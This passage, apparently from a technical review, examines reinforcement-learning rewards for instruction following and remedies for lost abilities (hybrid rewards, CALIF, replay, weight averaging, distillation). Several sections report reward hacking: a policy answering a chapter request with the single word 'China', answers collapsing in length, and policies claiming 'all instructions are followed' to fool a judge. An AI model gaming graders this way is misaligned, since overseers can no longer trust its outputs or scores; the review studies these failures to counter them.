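Such a penalty should work best when the training prompts contain no constraints and compliance falls only because other changes learned on them carry over to prompts with constraints. If the training prompts also contain word limits and the judge favors answers that exceed them, the reward and the second penalty would push the policy in opposite directions on very similar prompts, and γ would have to be large enough to outweigh the reward. The penalty might also fail to protect compliance with constraint types missing from the separate set. A developer could check this by training with some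 of IFEval's types and testing on IFBench.

The second penalty would also discourage improvement. Raising compliance from 72.5% to 85% would incur a penalty of about 0.04 nats, and any improvement in the content of the policy's answers to those prompts would increase the penalty further.

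## Whether adding the missing constraints to the reward solves the problem

A developer can add instruction following to the reward instead of holding the policy close to the starting model. Weng and colleagues tested this remedy most fully, using a hybrid reward that scores an answer's content, overall quality and compliance with constraints.

### The hybrid reward

Before training, GPT-5 writes a rubric of weighted criteria for each prompt. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, separately lists the explicit constraints that code can check, such as word counts and required phrases, and writes a checker for each. Weng and colleagues run each checker on a trial answer and discard any checker that still doesn't work after three rewrites. The rubric and checkers stay the same throughout training.

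During training, each answer gets up to three scores between 0 and 1:

- The rubric score, s_r, comes from a judge that marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or unmet (0). It is the weighted average of these marks.
- The overall score, s_g, comes from the same judge, which rates the whole answer from 0 to 10 without the rubric. Dividing by 10 puts it on the common scale.
- The checker score, s_c, is the share of checkers that the answer passes.

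The reward is

R = (s_r + s_c + α · s_g) / (2 + α)

If the prompt has no checkable constraints, s_c drops out and the divisor becomes 1 + α. The weight α starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 by step 800. Weng and colleagues reason that early answers differ a lot in overall quality, while later ones are so alike that the rubric and checkers separate them better. They didn't test other schedules. They also skip GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so small differences in score aren't magnified.

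Suppose the rubric for the autumn-leaf prompt has two criteria: explaining the loss of chlorophyll (weight 3) and saying where the red and yellow come from (weight 2). An excellent prose answer meets both, and the judge gives it a 9 overall. But it has 130 words and passes only one of the two checkers. A plain 90-word answer passes both checkers. It meets the chlorophyll criterion and partly meets the other, so its rubric score is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.8, and the judge gives it a 5 overall.

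At the start of training, the excellent answer earns (1 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.80 and the plain one earns (0.8 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.77. By step 800, they earn 0.75 and 0.90. The order switches at step 200, when α reaches 0.75, so in this example the same reward favors breaking the word limit before that step and keeping it afterward.

### Gains on four models

Weng and colleagues trained four models on about 13,000 prompts. The table gives their scores before and after training. The IFEval and IFBench scores are strict prompt-level accuracy.

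| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Arena-Hard | Creative Writing | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.1 → 69.2 | 13.4 → 21.3 | 2.7 → 4.1 | 37.8 → 44.9 | 50.4 → 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.4 → 86.5 | 29.4 → 35.9 | 14.7 → 22.0 | 59.4 → 79.8 | 70.0 → 76.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83.5 → 89.8 | 50.8 → 57.3 | 28.3 → 47.8 | 80.4 → 83.3 | 76.3 → 81.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.4 → 87.5 | 35.9 → 39.3 | 30.6 → 38.5 | 77.3 → 82.6 | 74.4 → 79.2 |

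Every score rose. GPT-4.1 graded the last three tests and had no part in training, which makes it less likely that the policies had merely learned what the training judge scores highly. The training did not weaken reasoning either. Weng and colleagues gave the two larger models three math and science tests, and the only decline was 0.7 points, for Qwen3-30B-A3B on graduate-level science questions.

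To see what each part of the reward adds, they trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with some parts removed and everything else unchanged.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and checkers | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Adding the checkers raised IFEval by 3.5 points and IFBench by 2.0, with no sign of harm to writing. A further experiment suggests why. Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts with 16 answers each and scored every answer ten times. The top-ranked answer met all the checkable constraints 48.0% of the time without the checkers and 69.5% with them. The checkers also made the training signal steadier, as an answer's advantage changed sign between one scoring and the next in 11.8% of cases, down from 18.6%.

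These ablations don't show that checkers repair a loss, because even training on the overall score alone raised IFEval. Rubicon-preview's IFEval score fell, while the hybrid reward raised the score of the same starting model, but the two runs differed in more than their rewards. The checklist study is better controlled, and in it the more complete reward prevented a loss without producing a gain.

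### Rewarding only the constraints

Unlike Weng and colleagues, *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) trained with checkers alone, using Qwen2.5-7B and the IFTrain prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues released alongside IFBench. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise, whatever else it contained.

The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8. One prompt was to write a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution using no word more than four times. The policy replied with the single word "China" and received full reward.

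Scores rose from 71.2 to 76.4 on IFEval and from 27.0 to 43.0 on IFBench. They fell slightly on two outside tests in which a model also grades content, from 39.2 to 37.4 and from 32.4 to 31.6.

Goldstein and colleagues then trained the same model on their own tasks, in which it writes a document on a given topic with constraints on particular sections. A judge checks whether each section covers the required content, and programs check the language, keywords and other exact constraints. The median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer with fewer than 30 words scored high.

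They attribute the difference to the content requirements. Because documents with outlines call for longer answers, they also trained on a version without outlines, which was closer in form to IFTrain, and again saw no collapse. The topics still differed, however. Removing only the content requirements from their own prompts would have been a cleaner test.

They also write that an answer meeting only the formatting constraints would earn almost nothing, but their formula allows more. Keyword and language constraints share 90% of the reward with content requirements, so if the two kinds are equally common, an answer could earn nearly half the reward without the required content. This training avoided the collapse but did little for instruction following elsewhere, adding about one point each on IFEval and IFBench and less than one on each outside test.

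Pyatkin and colleagues had already found a milder version of this trade-off in Tülu 3. Training it with checker rewards raised its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, alongside the IFEval gain and AlpacaEval loss already described. They then removed the constraints from the prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well the answers addressed the rest. The model from before this training scored higher. Math and general knowledge scores fell only 1.1 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MMLU, so the damage was mainly to the quality of open-ended answers.

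### Adding answer quality back

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this with a preference reward model. If V is the checker reward and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. After 1,100 steps, AlpacaEval was 31.6, close to its score of 33.5 before constraint training. IFEval was 86.1 and IFBench was 30, so the model kept about half of the gain on IFEval and a quarter of the gain on IFBench.

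Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, look for a correction that needs no additional model. They start from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every answer. The first term on the right is high when the answer meets the constraints, and checkers substitute for it. The second is high when the answer would be a natural reply to the request alone, and a reward based on checkers omits it. For "China", the first term is high and the second is very low.

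The obvious fix is to add a bonus for likelihood under the starting model, given only the request. Yoon and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, and the policy learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are very predictable. Their method, CALIF, instead rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the starting model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The average log-likelihood per token of each, given the request alone, sets the lower and upper bounds. During training:

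- below the lower bound, an answer earns only its checker reward, the share of constraints met
- within the range, it earns an extra 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint
- above the upper bound, it earns nothing

(If the bounds come out in the wrong order, the bonus disappears and the upper bound still applies.)

The table shows results on IFBench for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

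| Training | Prompts with constraints met | Quality | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checkers only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checkers and direct likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Across five model settings, training on checkers alone raised compliance from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised compliance to only 34.6%, but quality was 4.59. Some of the additional compliance from checker training had little value because the responses became much worse. Where checker training turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 under CALIF.

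CALIF also beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three tests with broader, model-graded requirements, while checker training did so in only 14. A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. At β = 0.05, it preserved the quality of Qwen3-1.7B's answers, but compliance rose by less than a point.

Likelihood is only a proxy for quality. Even a good answer may never earn the bonus if every third word is French, because it will look unlikely given the request alone. An unusually predictable answer earns nothing even if it is correct and compliant. Yoon and colleagues also tried basing the same bonus on a judge's rating. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, quality was higher than under CALIF in both models they tested (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95), but compliance was two to three points lower. This makes a judge-based bonus a reasonable alternative for developers who already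 run a judge.

The problem also occurs outside small experimental models. In all three pairs of released OLMo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version with additional reinforcement learning, which included checker rewards, met more constraints but gave worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request received a quality rating of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4. A checker would pass that answer, but its quality rating was 2.00.

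### Training on constraints without a general decline

*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that training on constraints need not damage other abilities. Its reward averages two pass-or-fail verdicts. Code decides whether an answer meets all the length, format and keyword constraints, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, decides whether it meets all the others. The 22,000 training instructions average 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints need QwQ-32B's judgment.

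After this training, the strict IFEval accuracy of Tülu 3 SFT, an early version of the model that Pyatkin and colleagues used, rose from 68.4 to 84.5, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's IFEval score rose from 59.9 to 75.6, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 16.6 to 15.5. Its scores on other general tests mostly held steady or improved, though one math score fell by 1.4 points.

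The AlpacaEval gain that Peng and colleagues found for Tülu shows that this reward can improve general answers, but it can't show that the reward would preserve an advantage the model had already gained. They started from a version that had not yet been through preference training. Pyatkin and colleagues started from a version that had, so it had much more to lose.

Still, the reward probably helped, because a model wrote most of the constraints by describing features of existing good answers, including their content and style. An answer that meets six such constraints will often be a decent answer to the request. In that respect, the reward is closer to the content requirements in *LIFT* than to a list of forbidden words.

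### What happens to an excellent answer that breaks one constraint

A developer who has scores for both quality and constraints must still decide how to combine them. The table below includes the excellent 130-word answer and the plain 90-word one from earlier, along with a one-word answer, "Chlorophyll." The one-word answer passes both checkers, meets neither rubric criterion and gets an overall score of 1.

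| Reward | Excellent, 130 words | Plain, 90 words | One word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward, start of training | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Hybrid reward, from step 800 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Share of constraints met | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing on constraints | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall score, counted only if all constraints pass | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A weighted sum lets quality make up for a broken constraint. That suits a mild preference about length but not a word limit that a web form enforces. The penalty for a violation also depends on how many constraints the prompt has. By step 800, failing one of two checkers lowers the hybrid reward by 0.25, and failing one of ten lowers it by 0.05.

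The correction by Pyatkin and colleagues has a similar weakness. If each constraint is worth one point, the excellent answer that meets one constraint earns 1 + 1 = 2, while a plain answer that meets both but scores below the reward model's threshold earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. CALIF's bonus is too small to rank a less compliant answer above a more compliant one when a prompt has only a few constraints. It mostly breaks ties between equally compliant answers, which is how Xu's propositions about ties suggest using a small reward.

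All-or-nothing scoring prevents a model from making up for a missed instruction by following others. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two alternatives when training Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model. A judge checked each answer against a rubric of the prompt's instructions. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an answer earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. The alternatives rewarded the share of criteria met, or the average of that share and the all-or-nothing score. The test used 1,645 prompts written by experts, many of them long conversations.

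| Reward | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Average of the two | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

He et al. conclude that the stricter, all-or-nothing reward works best. But their test counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, which favors the reward that does the same. The three scores in the last row of their table also average 52.8, not the listed 55.7. Rewarding the share of criteria met apparently lowered the single-turn score by 11 points and raised the multi-turn score by 13, which is odd enough that the two scores may be in the wrong columns. The all-or-nothing reward has the highest average either way, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

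A reward given only for meeting every constraint provides little training signal when the constraints are hard. Suppose a prompt has ten constraints and the policy meets each half the time, independently. One answer in 1,024 will meet them all, and a group of 16 answers will include one less than 2% of the time. In the other groups every answer gets a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO, even if some answers meet eight constraints and others two. Rewarding the share of constraints met would be more useful at that stage.

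All-or-nothing scoring also does not prevent empty answers, since the reward that led to the answer "China" was all-or-nothing. Preventing them depends on whether the list of requirements includes answering the question.

A gate counts the quality score only if the answer meets the requirements. In the last row of the table of rewards for the leaf answers, the excellent answer earns nothing, and the one-word answer earns very little because its quality is low. This is the only reward in the table that ranks the plain answer first and gives the one-word answer close to zero. But it gives an excellent answer of 101 words the same reward as a useless one of 500, and it has the same problem as all-or-nothing scoring when no answer passes.

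Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, apply a gate to whole groups of answers. Their tasks, such as revising a scientific paragraph, come with a reference answer. The main reward measures how likely the policy finds the reference answer after its own reasoning. The starting model also writes a few yes-or-no requirements for each task, and keeps only those that the reference answer meets. A group then has to pass two tests:

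- at least a set number of its answers must meet each requirement
- each of its highest-scoring answers must meet at least a set share of the requirements

Training skips any group that fails either test, so the policy doesn't learn from a group in which every answer is poor but some happen to score higher than others.

The reward for the excellent 130-word answer depends on the other answers in its group. If enough of them keep to the word limit, and the excellent answer meets enough of the remaining requirements, the group passes and the answer gets its full reward despite the violation. If the group fails, even the compliant answers earn nothing. Xu and colleagues report better results than their baselines on four datasets, covering scientific writing, medicine, contracts and finance. But their gate is a filter against bad updates and gives the policy little direct reason to meet a word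 limit. A developer who wants to enforce one should apply the gate to individual answers.

### Constraints that no program can check

Peng and colleagues provide the clearest case in which rewarding a model for constraints that a program can check improved compliance with those constraints but apparently worsened compliance with others. When they trained Tülu 3 SFT with only the code checks, strict IFEval accuracy rose from 68.4 to 74.7, but the score on CFBench, which tests a much wider range of constraints, fell from 63 to 59. When they also included the judge, the CFBench score rose to 72.

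Training doesn't always make a model worse at following constraints that the reward leaves out. The model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained got much better at following IFBench's constraints, even though none of those constraint types appeared in its training. They also tried leaving out one category at a time from the IFEval constraints used in training. Omitting letter case or format barely changed the IFEval score, while omitting length or keywords lowered it more. The policy can apparently learn some general ability to follow constraints, but a developer can't count on that ability to cover every kind.

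Tone, relevance and suitability for a reader need a judge, so a reward that includes every constraint can still be wrong. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 305 verdicts. The judge accepted 45 of the 78 answers that people had rejected, even though it saw only the relevant passage and one criterion at a time. In a separate study, He and colleagues trained a judge to check instructions, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

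Policies can exploit such errors. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues saw answers that included the claim "all instructions are followed", which led the judge to pass them. They added two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-assessment and one against answers that stop before the end, and report that this solved the problem. This exploit was easy to fix because it was obvious. A policy that learns to write answers that only sound suitable for a ten-year-old would be harder to catch. Their three tests also measure only instruction following, so they wouldn't reveal a decline in accuracy or depth.

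Adding the missing constraints to the reward therefore removes the loss where the added scores are accurate, and the hybrid reward did so with no visible harm to results on the tests Weng and colleagues ran. Where the added scores cover only what a program can check, the quality of the answer or compliance with constraints that need judgment tends to get worse instead. To find out which has happened, a developer has to test something the reward doesn't score, such as by having people check a sample of answers for the constraints that the judge handles worst.

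## Whether replay, mixed training and distillation preserve or restore the behavior

Adding constraints to the reward works only for behaviors that a developer knows are at risk. If instruction following declines because the model forgets it, the developer can leave the judge unchanged and either keep training the model on instruction following or restore the behavior by distilling it from an earlier version of the model.

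### Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning

OpenAI tried the first approach when it built InstructGPT, an early assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to imitate answers written by hired labelers, then used PPO to raise the models' scores from a reward model trained on the labelers' rankings. The resulting models did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an "alignment tax".

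Their remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes the PPO updates with updates on the kind of text that GPT-3 originally learned from:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

Here z is a passage of pretraining text, and γ sets how much that text counts. The last term rises when the policy assigns higher probability to such text. Unlike the KL penalty, this term keeps training the model on text outside the training prompts.

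Ouyang and colleagues report that the mix greatly reduced the losses without lowering labelers' preference for the model's answers. This result fits well with forgetting as the cause of the losses. If the reward model had given higher scores to answers that depended on worse reading comprehension, protecting reading comprehension should have made labelers prefer the answers less.

The result is weaker evidence about instruction following, which improved. Labelers found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3 did. A model learns most of this behavior after pretraining, from example answers and reinforcement learning, and web pages contain few requests for a reply in under 100 words. For a model that already follows instructions, the equivalent remedy would be to replay instruction data.

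### Averaging the weights from before and after training

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared replay with several alternatives in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B on example conversations and then on a reward model's scores. For the second stage, they mostly sampled 32 answers per prompt and trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring one. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while commonsense question answering improved at first and then declined.

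The simplest remedy did best. Let θ₀ be the model's weights before reward training and θ the weights after it. Weight averaging takes a point on the line between them:

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

The averaged model is the starting model when α = 0 and the fully trained one when α = 1. For a given reward, averaging preserved the old abilities better than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, penalties on changes in the weights and a penalty on differences from the starting model's outputs. Under PPO, it also did much better than KL penalties of 0.05 to 0.2.

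Replay used up to four times as much pretraining text as reward-training data. It did better than averaging on reading comprehension but not on commonsense questions or translation. The largest replay set had about 1.6 billion tokens, roughly 0.1% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, so it may have contained too little text relevant to some abilities.

Lin and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging with a simplified classifier that relies on many features, each of which fails with probability p. The two models being averaged use n features each and have m of them in common. Averaging helps more when the two tasks are similar than when they are unrelated, and the difference is

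F( √2 · (1 − p) · n / √(n + m) ) − F( (1 − p) · √n )

where F is a cumulative distribution function. If both models use the same features, m = n and the difference is zero. If they share none, the first argument is √2 times the second. The averaged model then draws on more features, which are less likely to all fail together.

Early layers of a network compute basic features that many tasks share, so by this argument averaging should help most there. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first eight of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, both the reward and the scores on the old tasks went up.

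Their method, Heterogeneous Model Averaging, therefore divides the network's layers into three parts and gives each part its own α. It fixes the average of the three values and looks for the combination with the highest reward. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, Lin and colleagues had the trained policy write answers, took about 2,000 high-scoring ones and chose the values that made those answers most likely. Dividing the network into six or nine parts gave slightly worse results, probably because the extra values overfitted to the reward.

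Lin and colleagues also applied the method to Zephyr-7B-β, an open model trained with DPO. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, but they came with no loss in preference. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 for general use. Under their formula, this value would give the starting model four fifths of the weight. That seems inconsistent with their finding that this setting doesn't reduce the reward, so they may have weighted the models the other way round.

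None of Lin and colleagues' tests measured compliance with constraints, and averaging may work less well when the judge favors answers that break them. If the answers' log probabilities change in proportion to changes in the model's weights, which is roughly true for small changes, averaging turns the optimal policy for a KL weight of β into the optimal policy for β/α, where α is the trained model's share of the average. In the example about autumn leaves, an equal average of the starting model and the optimum at β = 1 would be the optimum at β = 2, with 43% compliance and an average score of 7.1. A developer could get the same result from a stronger KL penalty. Averaging did better than the penalty in Lin and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the reward didn't encourage the loss of reading and translation ability.

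### Replaying constraint prompts

To rehearse instruction following itself, a developer could mix prompts with constraints into the judge's training prompts and score them with checkers. The made-up model with three weights shows what this costs. Its gradient for keeping an email short was (1, 1, 0), its gradient for math was (−1, 0, 1), and their dot product was −1. If a share ρ of each update comes from replayed emails, compliance changes in proportion to

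−(1 − ρ) + 2ρ

Compliance therefore stops falling when a third of the update comes from replay. At that share, math improves half as fast as it would without replay. If the two gradients conflicted less, a smaller share would be enough.

GRPO would also adjust the strength of replay automatically, because a group of answers that all pass the checker has no score differences to learn from. If a policy meets a constraint 99% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 answers contain a failure. At 90% compliance, 81% of groups do. Replay would therefore have little effect on training while compliance was high, and a larger effect as compliance fell.

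Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of two policies trained on the same learned judge, one with replayed constraint prompts and one without, that measures both compliance and judge scores. The closest evidence comes from training on several tasks together.

### Training on all tasks at once

Training a model on every task throughout prevents later stages from erasing what it learned in earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* therefore combines reasoning, agent and human-alignment training in a single reinforcement learning stage.

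In *CARE-RL*, Zhang and colleagues compared training on all tasks at once with training in stages, using the same prompts for both. When training on all tasks at once, they put the prompts in shared batches and normalized the advantages separately for each domain. The table's "IF" score is the average of each model's IFEval and IFBench scores.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, IF | Qwen2.5-7B, chat | Qwen3-4B, IF | Qwen3-4B, chat |
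|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 35.6 | 28.7 | 37.9 |
| IF, then math, then chat | 31.5 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 44.9 |
| IF, then chat, then math | 31.8 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| All at once | 31.6 | 39.1 | 35.9 | 43.3 |
| All at once, with gradient surgery | 32.9 | 41.6 | 36.6 | 45.0 |
| In stages, with distillation | 33.7 | 43.1 | 37.3 | 46.2 |

Training on all three tasks at once was no better for instruction following than training in stages, with differences within the noise. Qwen3-4B reached 38.6 when it trained on instruction following alone, so training on all three together lost about a quarter of the possible gain, even though there was no earlier stage to forget. The tasks apparently interfered with one another within each batch. Gradient surgery, which removes the conflicting part of each task's gradient, recovered some of the lost gain.

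Mixing seems to work better when the tasks are alike. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* combines multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output, such as answers in a required data format, in one training stage, and reports no losses on its benchmarks and a consistent improvement on IFBench during that stage. But when its developers added other domains to a later stage on long documents, scores on unrelated benchmarks fell. In the Rubicon experiments, training on creative and constraint rubrics together also often lowered overall performance. Open-ended chat and strict constraints may be particularly hard to combine.

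### Using an earlier version of the model as the teacher

Distillation in stages did better than mixing in the *CARE-RL* comparison, although it also involved extra training. The method, on-policy distillation, has the current model (the student) write an answer and an earlier version (the teacher) assign a probability to each of its tokens. The advantage of a token is

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

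Suppose the student begins its answer about leaves with a bullet point. The student gives the bullet a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives it 0.05. The bullet's advantage is ln(0.05/0.5), or −2.3, so training makes it less likely. If the teacher and student give the words of the explanation the same probabilities, the advantage of those words is zero and training leaves them as they are. GRPO can't adjust the bullet separately from the explanation in this way.

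The feedback is therefore much more detailed than a single score, and it doesn't require a judge, a checker or even a finished answer. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) notes that a developer whose software already includes a KL penalty can implement the method by changing one line of code so that the teacher replaces the reference model.

To test whether distillation can restore instruction following, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents, then measured the model's knowledge of the documents and its IFEval score.

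| Model | Knowledge of documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data consisted of Qwen3-8B's own answers to a broad set of prompts, so it was a form of replay. It prevented most of the loss, but no mixture of documents and chat kept the original IFEval score. LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, didn't prevent the loss either, and the model learned less about the documents.

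The distillation step used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and prompts from the same chat collection. The student regained four of the six points it had lost on IFEval. Its knowledge of the documents also improved, although this step didn't use them. Thinking Machines distilled only the 70/30 model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could repair the 40-point loss from training on documents alone.

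Another result suggests that imitating stored answers is an unreliable way to replay behavior. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B, a larger model, on the model's own answers, and its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. Each batch is a small sample that differs by chance from the model's distribution, so training changes the model even though in theory it has nothing to learn. After an update, the stored answers no longer match the model's new distribution. On-policy distillation avoids this because the student keeps writing new answers and the teacher stays fixed.

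All these losses came from supervised training, not from a learned judge, which affects how well the remedy works. The documents taught the model facts that it rarely needed for the chat prompts, so the student could return to its old behavior on those prompts without losing the facts. Training on a learned judge's score changes how the model answers chat prompts, and the developer would try to restore the old behavior on those same prompts. In the leaf example, successful distillation from the starting model would restore compliance to 70% but also return the average score to 6.3.

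The developer could reduce this drawback by distilling only on prompts with constraints. On other prompts, the policy would keep the style the judge scores highly, and it could learn when to use each style because the constraint is stated in the prompt. This would be much like the second KL penalty on constraint prompts, but after training on the judge's score instead of during it. If training on the judge's score had also improved the content of answers to constrained prompts, distillation would still remove that improvement.

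### Stage order and several teachers in Nemotron-Cascade 2

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* reduces the problem by using different teachers for different prompts. It describes an open model from NVIDIA with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. After supervised training, the stages are:

1. instruction following, scored by checkers
2. science questions, tool use and structured output
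3. distillation from several teachers
4. chat, scored by a learned judge
5. long documents, competitive programming and software engineering, in that order

The developers train instruction following first because they found that this training can lower Arena-Hard scores, while later training on a judge's score has a "negligible impact on instruction following scores". But in the same report, they justify distillation by saying that optimizing for human preferences "can partially trade off against instruction-following behavior", and the published scores only partly resolve this conflict.

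| Point in training | IFBench | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction-following stage | 83.1 | – | – |
| Just before distillation | – | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| After distillation | – | 85.5 | 71.0 |
| Finished model | 82.9 | 88.2 | 78.7 |

The IFBench score ended 0.2 points below its level after the first stage, which is less than the value of one of the test's 294 prompts. The whole sequence therefore preserved instruction following. But the effect of the judge stage can't be determined without IFBench scores from just before and just after it. The second stage raised the score, so the later stages must have lowered it, and the judge stage may have caused part of that drop.

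Both statements could be true, because the developers designed the judge stage to do little damage. It lasted only 25 to 30 steps, and it was the only stage for which they report a KL penalty, which had a weight of 0.03 and was meant to protect other abilities. The reward included a bonus for good, concise answers, which would counter a judge's usual preference for length. The model also reasoned before every answer. When the developers trained it to answer without reasoning as well, Arena-Hard improved slightly, but instruction following fell so much that they couldn't fully regain the earlier gains. Evidently, the judge stage has a negligible effect on instruction following only under the right settings.

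The distillation stage used three teachers, a supervised model and two models trained from it. The supervised model taught math, a copy trained further on the judge's score taught chat, and the best checkpoint from the first two stages taught instruction following, science and tool use. Each prompt came from one of these domains, and only that domain's teacher graded the student's tokens. The student could therefore learn the style the judge scores highly from the chat teacher while the instruction-following teacher preserved its ability to follow constraints.

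Training usually converged within 40 to 50 steps. The developers compared 52 steps of distillation with 160 steps of training on the judge's score, starting from the same checkpoint. Distillation did better on hard prompts (85.5 against 80.7) and about equally well on creative writing (71.0 against 71.2). However, this comparison doesn't count the chat teacher's training, which included its own training on a judge's score.

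### Distillation as the last stage

*GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a 744-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks, and then on general conversation, with distillation as the last stage. The conversation stage combines rules, reward models and prompted judges, and failure to follow instructions counts as a basic error, as do factual mistakes.

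Each training stage can weaken abilities learned in earlier ones, so the final stage uses the finished checkpoints from those stages as teachers. Its prompts come from the teachers' reinforcement learning data, mixed in chosen proportions. The loss is the same as in the reasoning stage, except that the difference between the teacher's and the student's log probabilities replaces the advantage. This doesn't require comparing several answers to the same prompt, so the student generates only one answer per prompt, and each batch can cover 1,024 prompts.

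If distillation is the last stage, no later training can undo the instruction following it restores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* puts distillation in the middle, so the restored behavior lasts only if the later stages are short or harmless. If the judge gives higher scores to answers that break constraints, any further training on its score will start to lower compliance again, however well distillation restored it.

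Distillation has spread quickly. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's larger Nemotron 3 Ultra learns from more than ten teachers, each trained for its own domain. This shows that developers find distillation useful for combining skills, but it is weak evidence about whether it preserves or restores instruction following.

### What each remedy needs and what it protects

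| Remedy | What the developer needs | Cost in preference or judge score | What it can protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying pretraining text | Some of the old text | None that labelers noticed in InstructGPT | Abilities that the text exercises |
| Replaying constraint prompts | Old prompts and checkers | Depends on how much the tasks conflict | Those constraints and similar ones |
| Training on all tasks at once | Prompts and rewards for every task | 1.8 points of chat score for Qwen3-4B | Those tasks and similar ones |
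| Weight averaging | The old checkpoint | Usually some reward | Any old behavior, in part |
| On-policy distillation | The old checkpoint and suitable prompts | Small if a separate teacher covers chat | Whatever the teacher does on those prompts |

Weight averaging is the easiest to try, since it takes no further training and a developer can test several values of α on a finished model. It is also the only one of these remedies that needs no old data or prompts, which makes it attractive for behaviors that nobody thought to list, such as replying in the user's language or leaving quoted text unchanged. But it reduces wanted and unwanted changes alike, so protecting such a behavior also undoes some of what training achieved.

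Distillation is more selective and still doesn't require a list of behaviors. If the teacher replies in German to a German prompt, the student learns to do the same without a rule for it. The developer does have to choose the prompts, and English prompts alone might not preserve this habit. The choice may matter less than it seems, because in another experiment by Thinking Machines, a base model came close to its teacher's score on a math competition after training on many of its own answers to a single problem. It is unknown whether instruction following carries over as easily from a few prompts.

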